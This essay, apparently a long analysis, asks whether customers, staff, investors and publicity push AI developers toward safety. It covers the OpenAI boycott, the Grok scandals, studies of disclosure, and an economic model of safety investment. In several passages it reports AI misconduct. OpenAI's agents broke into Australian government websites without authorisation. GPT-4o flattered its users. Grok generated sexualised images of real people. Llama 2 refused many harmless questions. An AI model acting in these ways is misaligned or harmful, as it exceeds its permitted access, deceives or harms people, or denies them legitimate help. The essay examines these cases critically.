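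The other measures also suggest a small loss. Downloads rose by 14% on the Friday, then fell by 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, ending about 6% below where they had started. The number of Americans using the app each day was 2% lower than the week before. Website visits appeared to fall by 17%, but that figure compares a Sunday with a Monday, and many people use ChatGPT for work.

According to later Sensor Tower figures reported by Futurism, ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April. ChatGPT had nearly twice as many weekly users as a year before, so user growth alone probably explains more than half of April's increase. This suggests that most of the surge was over within two months.

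The boycott can be compared with what was already happening by using market share estimates from the analytics firm Apptopia. These come from its monthly briefing, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), and from the briefing's May edition.

| Month in 2026 | ChatGPT's share of daily US chatbot-app users | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | 1.5% |
| February | 42% | 4% |
| March | 38.7% | 10% |
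| April | 38.1% | 13.1% |

ChatGPT's share fell by about three percentage points in March, after the Pentagon deal, but it had fallen by about the same amount in February, almost all of it before the deal. The share had been falling since August 2025, when it was 57%, and Google's Gemini had gained the most. By March the decline was more than six months old, so that month's figures alone are poor evidence that the boycott reduced ChatGPT's share.

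Claude clearly gained from the dispute. Its US downloads rose by 37% on the day Anthropic lost its contract and by 51% the day after, and it became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Only 6% of American adults had ever used Claude, according to a Pew Research Center survey from the week before, so the dispute introduced it to many people. Apptopia nevertheless attributes most of Claude's success to a better product and to advertising. Claude had been climbing since late January, and it ranked 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl adverts (Fortune, 2026). Consumer spending on Claude had started to accelerate around the end of 2025, according to card data in The New Consumer's *Focus on AI* (2026). The news probably brought many people to Claude in those few days, and the product gave them a reason to keep using it.

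By May, 65.8% of Claude's users were also using ChatGPT, up from 58.3% in January, and Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users. But people who already had ChatGPT and then downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. In June, ChatGPT's share rose for the first time in eleven months, though only because other apps lost users faster.

The boycott probably cost OpenAI little revenue. The OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an entry in its incident database with an AI-generated summary, put the number of participants at over 1.5 million, or one in 600 of ChatGPT's weekly users. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* assumed a much larger loss of 10 million users, of whom 5% had been paying. On those assumptions, OpenAI would lose about $10m a month, which over a year is 0.4%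 of a revenue target of roughly $30bn. Boycotters may be more likely than the average user to have a subscription, but even three times that loss would be just over 1% of the target.

Altman still gave way within days. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*, he wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and said OpenAI would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens. The lost subscriptions seem too small to explain this, but OpenAI could not yet know how small the loss would be, and it also had to worry about its own employees.

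### What businesses pay for

Business customers brought in more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue by spring 2026, and the company expected them to bring in as much as consumers by the end of the year. They can also learn more about a model than an ordinary user can. A bank, for example, can run the model on thousands of its own documents, ask for an independent security audit and keep a record of the model's mistakes.

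Switching AI providers takes a business more work, because it has to rewrite its instructions to the model, repeat its tests and sometimes retrain its staff. Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm, found in a 2025 survey that only 11% of companies had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider. Consumers were far less loyal. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that more firms were using several models but that most still relied mainly on one. A firm that already uses a second model can threaten to leave, which gives it some influence even if it stays.

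Surveys suggest that businesses care about security, but mostly their own. Andreessen Horowitz, another venture-capital firm, asked 100 chief information officers in 2025 how they chose models, and found that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability. (Both firms own stakes in AI developers, so neither is neutral.) Buyers who worry about security usually want to know whether the developer will leak their files or train on them, and they can be indifferent to whether the model would help a stranger plan a cyberattack.

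Developers respond quickly when buyers worry about risks to themselves. In spring 2023 engineers at Samsung pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, and the company banned such tools from its devices. Apple, JPMorgan Chase and others also imposed limits. That August OpenAI tried to win companies back by launching a business version of ChatGPT and promising not to train its models on their data. By October 2025 Samsung's IT subsidiary had agreed to resell the business version in South Korea.

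Contracts show the same priorities. In 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic offered to cover some customers' legal costs if a copyright owner sued over their models' output. Large customers can also get guarantees about how often a service will be available. But developers warn in their standard terms that the output may be wrong, and they commonly limit their liability to about what the customer paid over the previous year. A hospital that pays $2m a year and loses $50m because of a model's mistake could then recover about 4% of the loss, and a patient harmed by the mistake would have no contract with the developer.

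When customers leave, it is usually over failures that hurt them directly. In 2024 McDonald's ended a trial of IBM's automated ordering at more than 100 drive-throughs, after customers had posted videos of the system getting orders badly wrong. In November 2025 OpenAI dropped its analytics supplier, Mixpanel, after attackers broke into Mixpanel's systems and stole the names and email addresses of some OpenAI customers. It is hard to find cases of a business leaving a frontier developer because the developer's models endangered other people, though some may have happened without publicity.

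The Pentagon broke with Anthropic because it considered the developer too restrictive. This is the best-known case of a large customer leaving a frontier developer over safety. The contract was worth up to $200m, about twenty times the monthly loss that The Algorithmic Bridge estimated for the boycott of OpenAI. Caution can also lose a company business, and buyers with a lot of money may be the ones who want less caution.

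### What staff know, and what they stand to lose

Employees see test results the company doesn't publish and hear the arguments over whether to launch. Skilled researchers can also find another job within days, often at higher pay. Their main reason to stay is usually their shares, which they earn over several years and which may be worth far more than their salary.

Until May 2024 OpenAI used those shares to keep former employees quiet. It asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. The agreements lowered the probability that a failure would be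 discovered, because they silenced the people best able to describe it.

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreements in Vox on 17 May. Two leaders of OpenAI's long-term safety research, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned, and Leike wrote that same day that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, but Vox then published company documents that contained the threat and bore his signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI promised not to take back anyone's shares and released most former employees from their promise.

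No regulator had ordered the reversal, and customers had hardly reacted. But every current employee had just learned that OpenAI might confiscate part of their pay, and every applicant could read about it. The scandal was unusually effective because it harmed the people OpenAI most needed to keep. The reversal is weaker evidence of how the company would react if its employees were worried only about harm to strangers.

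Safety researchers kept leaving OpenAI. In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on its long-term safety problems were gone. Leike moved to Anthropic, so OpenAI's loss strengthened a competitor. But resignations also leave behind a staff less likely to object the next time, because the people who care most about safety tend to leave first.

Staff can also use their power against caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He returned within five days. Many employees trusted Altman more than the board, which had barely explained its decision. They were also about to sell shares at an $86bn valuation, and those shares would have become nearly worthless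 if the company had collapsed. Employees with large stakes lose money when the company's reputation suffers, but also when the company slows down and a competitor overtakes it.

Some staff opposed OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits on military use, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026. This may help explain why Altman amended the contract so quickly, because a few hundred researchers would have been much harder to replace than 1.5 million users, most of whom paid nothing.

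In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. One reason they appealed to the government instead of threatening to resign is the race that Askell and colleagues described. Staff who slowed down only their own company might lose influence over a technology that would arrive just as soon anyway. Signing a letter with 1,100 others is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up shares, so it is weaker evidence of how many would leave.

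It is harder to establish whether a reputation for safety helps a company recruit. In 2025 the venture-capital firm SignalFire found that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way. Researchers may prefer a developer known for caution, but OpenAI also had more engineers to lose, Anthropic's shares were rising quickly, and people often follow former colleagues. Google DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its staff, though it had not built its reputation on safety to the same extent.

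Money can also outweigh reputation when researchers choose an employer. In summer 2025 Meta hired several of OpenAI's researchers, reportedly offering some people packages worth $100m or more. A developer with a bad reputation could therefore still hire researchers, but would have to pay them more. If it employed 1,000 researchers at $1m each and had to pay 10% more because people distrusted it, the extra cost would be $100m a year, nearly as much as OpenAI would lose in subscriptions if 10 million users left. Outsiders would not see this cost, because it would look like ordinary competition for staff.

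### Grok and xAI's investors

Investors in a private company can ask for its accounts and question its managers before they invest. Afterwards, they often can't sell their shares without the company's consent, so their main power is to refuse the next round of funding or insist on a lower share price. xAI needed a lot of new money in 2025 and 2026, while its chatbot Grok caused two international scandals.

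On 8 July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on X, the social network xAI also owned. xAI had recently instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company deleted posts and apologised, blaming a code change for making Grok imitate extremist users. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, and Poland's government said it would complain to the European Commission.

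The second scandal did far more harm. From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok to edit photographs of real women to show them wearing bikinis or less, and it complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI first restricted the feature to paying customers and then, in mid-January, said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people in this way.

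| Date | Grok and the regulators | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Start of July 2025 | | xAI completes $10bn of borrowing and share sales |
| 8–14 July 2025 | Grok praises Hitler; xAI apologises | SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, reportedly agrees to invest $2bn; the Pentagon awards xAI a contract worth up to $200m |
| 6 January 2026 | Second scandal under way | xAI announces that it has raised $20bn, against a target of $15bn |
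| 10–26 January 2026 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; Britain, California and the EU open investigations | |
| 28 January 2026 | | Tesla discloses a $2bn investment in xAI |
| 2 February 2026 | | SpaceX buys xAI, valuing it at $250bn |

When Musk merged X into xAI in March 2025, he valued the combined company at $113bn. Less than a year later, after two scandals, SpaceX paid more than twice as much for it. But several of these deals are weak evidence that investors didn't care about the scandals. xAI had raised the $10bn before Grok praised Hitler. Investors had probably agreed the terms of the $20bn round before the scandal over the images had properly begun. Musk ran both SpaceX and xAI, so independent buyers and sellers did not negotiate the price that SpaceX paid.

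The better evidence is that outsiders invested anyway. Nvidia, the fund manager Fidelity and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund were among the investors in the January round, and all of them already knew about the events of July. They may have demanded an undisclosed discount, but xAI still raised a third more than it had planned.

They had some reason to be relaxed, because Grok was still gaining users. Its share of daily US chatbot-app users reached a record 15.2% in January, the month of the second scandal, up from 1.6% a year earlier, according to data that Fortune published. The people who asked for the pictures got what they wanted, while the victims were the people in the photographs, many of whom could do nothing to xAI except complain to somebody with more power. If the publicity attracted more customers than it repelled, λ was negative, meaning that the market was rewarding the company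 for the harm.

Grok's daily US users then fell by 28.2% between April and June, and Apptopia found that those leaving were casual users. The decline could be a delayed punishment for the scandal, but it began to show three months afterwards, and more of Grok's remaining users were trying Claude and ChatGPT. Microsoft's consumer chatbot, Copilot, lost 60% of its daily US users in the first five months of the year without any comparable scandal. Competition is the simpler explanation for both declines.

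Governments had more effect on xAI than customers or investors did, as with Cruise. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI from their markets within two weeks of the first widely reported images, and restored access after it promised safeguards. Since xAI's merger with SpaceX, it has been even harder to tell how much Grok's behavior hurts the company with investors, because they are also investing in rockets and satellite internet.

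Investors have been just as willing to fund OpenAI. At the end of March 2026, a month after the Pentagon deal, the company closed a funding round that valued it at $852bn, though it had announced most of the money before the boycott began. In late September Australia's prime minister revealed that OpenAI's agents had broken into government websites in June, including a data portal for the public health system. Officials did not learn of the breach for almost three months, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

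Within a week of the prime minister's announcement, OpenAI was planning to raise $30bn at a valuation of about $1.4tn, almost two thirds more than in March, Palazzolo reported in *Why OpenAI's DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up*. On 2 October the company disclosed another break-in at an Australian agency, according to ABC News. The fundraising was still only a plan, and investors may have asked for a lower price afterwards. If the break-ins lowered the price by 5%, OpenAI lost about $70bn in value, and only the people negotiating the deal would know.

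## What companies change after being caught

Losing customers, staff or market value makes a company safer only if the company then changes how it works. It might work on its publicity instead. Conduct is harder to measure than share prices because companies rarely publish records of how carefully they test, but researchers have measured it for software patches, mine safety, face-analysis software and security hiring.

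### Faster patches

Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang (2010) studied whether software vendors patch a flaw sooner once it is public. They used records from CERT and the security site SecurityFocus, in which some flaws became public before a patch existed and others stayed secret until the vendor was ready. On any given day, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was about two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. For example, if disclosure raised that daily chance from 1% to 2.5%, half of all flaws would have a patch within 28 days instead of 69.

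Publicity may not explain the whole difference, because the person who finds a flaw often decides whether to publish it, and may decide differently for dangerous flaws. In data that Arora and his co-authors released, public flaws took longer to patch than privately reported ones, according to Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016). The post suggests that people report the worst flaws privately and that vendors fix those first, which would hide any benefit of publicity. After adjusting for severity, it concludes that disclosure does speed up patching. But it appears to misread its own model, in which a positive coefficient means a shorter wait. If so, the figures imply that vendors patched privately reported flaws of average severity sooner than public ones in 2001 and 2002, and later only in 2003. The result therefore depends heavily on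 how researchers adjust for differences between flaws, although Arora and his co-authors found a similar effect in a second set of data.

Publishing a working attack, rather than just announcing a flaw, may not help. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited, which found that releasing attack code before a patch was available gave criminals a head start without making companies fix the problem more urgently.

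### Safer mines

A study of American mines comes closer to measuring prevention than evidence of faster patching does, because patching repairs flaws that already exist. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, mainly a financial reform, required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety citations in their financial reports. They also had to file a separate notice whenever an inspector issued an "imminent danger order", which signals a particularly serious hazard. The federal mine-safety agency already published these records on its website, so Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, could estimate the effect of putting the same facts in front of investors.

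Researchers compared mines belonging to 151 registered companies with mines whose owners did not have to file. Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that productivity fell by 0.9%. That small loss suggests that companies changed the work itself, since miners who stop to make a tunnel safe dig less coal.

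A comparison group was essential because mines were becoming safer anyway. ISHN, a trade magazine, reported that inspectors cited 18% fewer violations in 2012 than in 2010. In April 2010, three months before the Act became law, an explosion killed 29 people at Upper Big Branch, a coal mine owned by a listed company. Inspectors then paid special attention to mines with bad records. If listed companies owned more of those mines, tougher inspections could explain part of the improvement.

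Companies may also have reported fewer injuries without preventing any. Under-reporting is common in mining. In Illinois, 71% of mining-related compensation claims were missing from the federal injury data, according to the UIC MINER Center's *U.S. Department of Labor Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA)*. But citations fell by almost as much as injuries, and companies can't reduce citations by under-reporting because government inspectors write them. CLEAR's *What do we know about the effectiveness of mine health and safety* (2021), a review funded by the US Department of Labor, rated the study's causal evidence "moderate", the middle of three grades.

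It is less certain that investors caused the change. The median share-price reaction to a citation was 1.4 percentage points worse when the citation appeared in an SEC notice as well as on the agency's website, and mutual funds reduced their holdings by more than twice as much after an imminent danger order. However, *How Disclosure Requirements Move Markets* (Awuah-Offei, 2020) compared mining companies with similar firms and found no significant difference in returns, though that result was preliminary and covered few disclosures. Managers may also have disliked signing a financial report that listed their safety violations, regardless of what investors thought.

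Fines can change conduct too. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) found that injuries fell by 20% and productivity by 6% after inspectors cited a coal mine for a "flagrant" violation, which carries a penalty of up to $220,000. The lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries. These mines had just been caught, so their 20% fall doesn't show that fines work better than disclosure. The 13% fall under the SEC rule is better evidence of deterrence, because that rule applied to every registered owner, including those with no recent accident.

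Woody objects in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that a rule covering only registered companies leaves out all other mines. A similar rule for AI would not have covered OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for most of their history.

### Face analysis after a public audit

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. All three products misjudged darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies the results privately that December, and *The New York Times* published them two months later, naming the companies.

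*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named. The table gives the gap between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
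| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |

IBM released a new version after 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii did so after about 190. Because the audit named several competitors at once, a company that did nothing risked looking worse than the others.

But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. They may have improved just as fast from a worse starting point, and with only five companies, chance could account for much of the difference. The named companies may also have tuned their products to this test. The researchers had not shared the photographs, but their paper contained enough information for a company to assemble a similar set. On its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, counting only results with a confidence score of at least 99%. Raji and Buolamwini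 measured 17%.

The people whose faces the software misread were mostly not the companies' customers, so the theory would predict a weak response. But this repair was unusually attractive because more varied training photographs made the products more accurate overall, which paying customers also wanted. The repair was also narrow. In 2019 the US government's standards agency, NIST, tested 189 algorithms, many of which check whether two photographs show the same person. Those algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African-American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, depending on the algorithm. IBM created a new problem when it tried to do better, by building a collection of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

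### Hiring after a data breach

Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022), in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, used job adverts to see whether companies responded to a breach by improving security or by managing the fallout. They compared companies before and after a breach with companies that had not yet suffered one. A breach made a company about two percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job, and the effect was strongest three months after the announcement. Losing paper records had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the companies advertised these jobs simply because they were growing.

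The chance of advertising for lawyers or public-relations staff rose by about the same amount. In a later version of the study, the researchers found that companies often looked for public-relations staff first. They estimated that a breached company was willing to pay an extra $61,961 a year in wages for all three kinds of staff combined, which is not enough to hire one experienced security specialist.

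Publicity seemed to improve how companies responded. When a breach drew a lot of news coverage and online searches, companies shifted their job adverts towards security and away from law and public relations. But the breaches that attract the most attention also tend to need the most repair, so the damage itself may explain part of this shift. An advert also shows only that a company intended to hire. Some companies were probably replacing people they had dismissed, and most of the security jobs involved detecting attacks, not preventing them. The adverts also don't show whether the companies suffered fewer breaches later.

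### Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing

In 2001 the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through flaws in Microsoft's web-server software. Gartner, a research firm that advises large companies on technology, recommended that businesses hit by both worms start looking for an alternative to the software. In January 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, sent all staff a memo called "Trustworthy Computing". He wrote that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, they should choose security.

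The next month Microsoft halted new work on Windows and had about 8,500 people search the existing code for flaws. The search was meant to take a month but took about two, cost roughly $100m and delayed the next server version of Windows. Microsoft then turned the exercise into a permanent procedure, the Security Development Lifecycle, which requires engineers to think through possible attacks before they write a program and to review its security before release.

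Microsoft's own figures suggest this worked. It counted 66 vulnerabilities in Windows Vista in the first year after its release, compared with 119 in Windows XP. For its database software, the number found in the first three years fell from 34 in the 2000 version to three in the 2005 version. Counts like these also depend on how hard people look, and by the time of Vista many attackers had moved on to browsers and other companies' programs. Older Microsoft code also stayed in use, and the Slammer and Blaster worms spread in 2003, after the memo.

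Microsoft's share price gave it little reason to make such a large effort. In Telang and Wattal's data, the company's average loss after a flaw became public was indistinguishable from zero. Complaints from large customers, and the possibility that they would move their servers to Linux, a free operating system, probably had more influence.

The improvement in Microsoft's culture didn't last. The company dissolved its separate Trustworthy Computing group in 2014. In 2024 the government panel that investigated the theft of officials' email cited Gates's memo and concluded that Microsoft had drifted away from it. That May the chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to put security ahead of new features, almost exactly as Gates had in 2002.

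### What AI developers changed

Most publicly reported chatbot failures seem to change nothing. Le Jeune and colleagues, who work for a company that sells AI testing, found that 69% of the incidents they reviewed led to no change in how the system operated. In 19% of cases the company patched the system, and in 12% it shut the system down. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, found some kind of response in 71% of 9,705 news articles about AI incidents. The two figures are compatible, because the second covers anything that anyone did about a failure, including lawsuits, new regulations and apologies. Denials appeared often enough for the researchers to add a category called "Avoidance & Denial". (A language model extracted and sorted these responses, and the researchers checked samples by hand.)

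Five prominent cases show what prompted developers to act and how well the changes worked.

| Product | What came first | Main change | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Users' complaints | OpenAI withdrew it (April 2025) | The next model flattered users less in OpenAI's tests |
| ChatGPT for teenagers | Lawsuit | Parental controls (September 2025) | An outside test of the underlying model still found harmful answers |
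| Character.AI | Lawsuit | No open-ended chat for under-18s (November 2025) | Milder safeguards had already failed |
| Gemini's pictures of people | Ridicule online | Six-month suspension (February 2024) | Critics reported a different bias in 2025 |
| Google's AI Overviews | Ridicule online | New filters (May 2024) | Misleading medical advice in 2026 |

After withdrawing the flattering update to GPT-4o, OpenAI said it would test for flattery before each launch and treat behaviour problems as a reason to stop the launch. When it released GPT-5 that August, it reported that the share of sycophantic answers in its tests had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. But paying customers could still choose GPT-4o until February 2026.

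OpenAI announced parental controls for teenagers' use of ChatGPT a week after the Raine family sued the company on 26 August 2025, and released them at the end of September. The controls let parents set hours when their child cannot use ChatGPT, and warn parents if the system detects signs of acute distress. After the lawsuit but before the release, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about children's safety. OpenAI wanted both attorneys general to approve its corporate restructuring, so the regulators could have influenced how much it did.

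In October the Center for Countering Digital Hate sent 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and similar subjects to two of OpenAI's models. It judged 53% of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's. OpenAI replied that the test had used its interface for software developers, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards. The seven lawsuits filed in November are poor evidence that the problem recurred, because they mostly concerned earlier conversations.

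Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, changed its rules repeatedly. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother sued eight months later, and the company announced new safety measures the same day. A second lawsuit followed in December, and within days the company announced a separate model for teenagers. In September 2025 the campaign group ParentsTogether Action reported that researchers using children's accounts had recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours. In late October, a day after two senators proposed banning AI companions for minors, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. Its chief executive said under-18s made up less than 10% of its users, so it gave up a fairly small part of its business.

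Google made changes in both of its cases without needing a lawsuit or regulator to force it. Gemini began to draw people again in August 2024, at first only for some paying customers. In December 2025, *The Guardian* reported that a newer Google image model repeatedly drew white people surrounded by Black children when asked to show volunteers helping children in Africa.

In May 2024, AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results, included advice to put glue on pizza and eat rocks. Google said it had made more than a dozen improvements, including limits on the use of jokes and forum posts as sources. It then extended the feature to most of the world. In January 2026, *The Guardian* found misleading medical advice in the summaries, including on what people with pancreatic cancer should eat.

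In these cases, publicity alone got companies to make changes quickly when anyone could see the fault in a screenshot. Harm to teenagers happened in private conversations, and the companies acted only when grieving parents sued. Grok's image scandal was highly visible, yet xAI fully restricted the feature only after governments had begun to block it, perhaps because many users liked it. Five famous cases can't establish a general rule, and they exclude any failure that a company fixed before the public noticed.

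### Harmful responses

A company can also learn to hide its failures better. In 2016 hackers stole data about 57 million of Uber's customers and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the company over an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. It told the public about the breach a year later, under a new chief executive. A jury convicted its former head of security, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the investigation. Being caught once gave Uber more reason to conceal the second breach, because the company knew regulators would examine it closely.

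Companies can avoid embarrassing evidence by not collecting it. In 2021 a former Facebook employee leaked internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers. Four years later, current and former staff told Congress that the company, by then called Meta, had responded by having lawyers screen and sometimes block research into children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research. If the allegation is true, the leak made later failures less likely to be discovered, and managers would also have known less about the harm.

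Outside researchers are easier to obstruct when they depend on the company for access. After the illustrator Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of film stills, Midjourney suspended his account. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a small organisation, in 2023 over its reports on hate speech. A judge dismissed the case the following year, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism, but the group still had to pay for its defence.

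Companies may also be tempted to repair only the fault that people have seen, because this takes little effort and satisfies anyone who repeats the original test. In 2015 Google Photos labelled two Black people as gorillas. Google apologised and stopped the software from labelling anything a gorilla, and journalists who tested it in 2018 and 2023 found that it still could not identify the animals. The insult did not recur, but removing the label did not show that the software had learned to tell the faces apart. Google responded similarly to the medical errors in AI Overviews. It removed the summaries for some questions about liver tests, but *The Guardian* found that slightly different wording brought them back.

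Developers can also make a model refuse too much. Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused to answer 38% of them. Refusals rarely make headlines, so a developer that worries mainly about its reputation will give too little weight to the people who needed an answer. But customers do notice. In October 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, that this had made it less useful to many people, and that the company would relax the limits. Excessive refusals can create pressure to remove safeguards, including ones that were working.

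### Caution before an incident

When a company improves after a failure, the improvement comes too late for the first people harmed. Deterrence has to work earlier, by making the company spend money on preventing a failure that may never happen. Of the studies above, only the one on mines comes close to measuring this. In the others, Arora and his co-authors studied flaws that already existed, the face-analysis companies had already sold biased products, and the companies hiring security staff had already lost data. Even after an incident, companies rarely add the risk to their investor filings.

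OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra falls between these cases. The model had harmed no customers, but the company had disclosed its agents' break-ins days earlier. Those incidents may have made its managers take the new test results more seriously.

Anthropic's training delay looks more like caution in advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage that uses most of the computing power, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new model for research into making models more capable.

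The delay may have set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Their estimate is for AI as a whole, so it is weak evidence of how much progress the company lost, but it suggests that the delay alone could not have made anyone else much safer.

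Even if Anthropic had no incident of its own, it could learn from OpenAI's, which had been in the news for months. That still counts as caution here, because Anthropic acted before its own model had hurt anybody. Outsiders have only Amodei's word that nothing had gone wrong internally, and the previous sections give reasons a company might not report a near miss.

Amodei's motives are harder to judge. Anthropic had a reputation for safety and newly listed shares, so Klein and Leffler would expect it to protect its future business. But Amodei might have ordered the delay anyway, because he was worried about the model or wanted to persuade governments to restrain all AI developers. The delay could also improve Anthropic's reputation, but only because the company announced it.

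## Competition, shared reputations and catastrophic harm

How much a developer gains from caution also depends on other companies. Many people use its models through products built by other businesses. Competitors may win its customers after a failure, or lose their own if the public stops trusting the whole industry. A large enough disaster could do more harm than any company could pay for.

### Competing deployers and their provider

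*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing deployers. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot cuts their costs, but if it gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a penalty. The provider loses nothing directly, because it doesn't fully control how the agencies use the model.

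The provider moves first, by deciding how much safety training to do. Each deployer then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much safety training to add, and finally decides how much to sell. Its cost per sale is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost that safety training cannot remove, and b is the extra cost of accidents without safety training. The deployer trains the model on k examples of its own, and the provider trains it on n general ones. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's examples fit the deployer's business less well than the deployer's own. At ρ = 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples have the same effect as 100 of the deployer's. β measures how quickly accidents become rarer with more training.

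A deployer keeps adding examples until the next one would cost more than it saves, which gives it a target for the total:

K = (β × b × A / s)^(1/(1+β))

Each example costs the deployer s, and A measures how much profit the deployer loses when its cost per sale rises. The deployer counts the provider's work towards the target and pays for the rest.

Competition makes deployers invest more than is best for the industry's profit. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when sales move between its members. If five deployers sell fairly similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β is 1, each aims for about 53% more safety training than would maximise their joint profit. This is still about 3% less than would be best for the companies and their customers together, even before counting the harm that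 accidents do to customers. If the products were more alike, competition could push the deployers past that level too.

However, each deployer has less reason to be careful when it has more competitors, because it sells less and so gains less from lowering its cost per sale. On the same assumptions, going from two deployers to ten reduces the target by a third.

The provider may invest too little in safety training because it pays the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit. Suppose the training would cost $10m and save each of five deployers $4m, or $20m in total. If the provider can bargain for 40% of the savings, it would earn only $8m, so it doesn't do the training. The deployers would gain by jointly paying the provider to do it, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has decided. Tsoy finds that the provider invests more if it charges a subscription than if it charges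 for each piece of text, because a subscription lets it keep more of the benefit.

As long as the deployers still add their own training, they make up for whatever the provider leaves out. The final products are just as safe, but five companies each do work that one could have done for all of them. The provider's choice changes the number of accidents only if the provider alone would do more training than the deployers are aiming for.

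A deployer that invests more than is best for profit may still invest much less than is best for society, because b includes only the harm the deployer itself bears. If β is 1 and the deployer bears a fifth of the harm, it aims for 45% of the training it would want if it bore all the harm. Tsoy's model also leaves out the race to launch, because safety training in it costs money but never delays a product. The model doesn't cover catastrophic risks, only smaller errors that become steadily rarer as companies train on more data.

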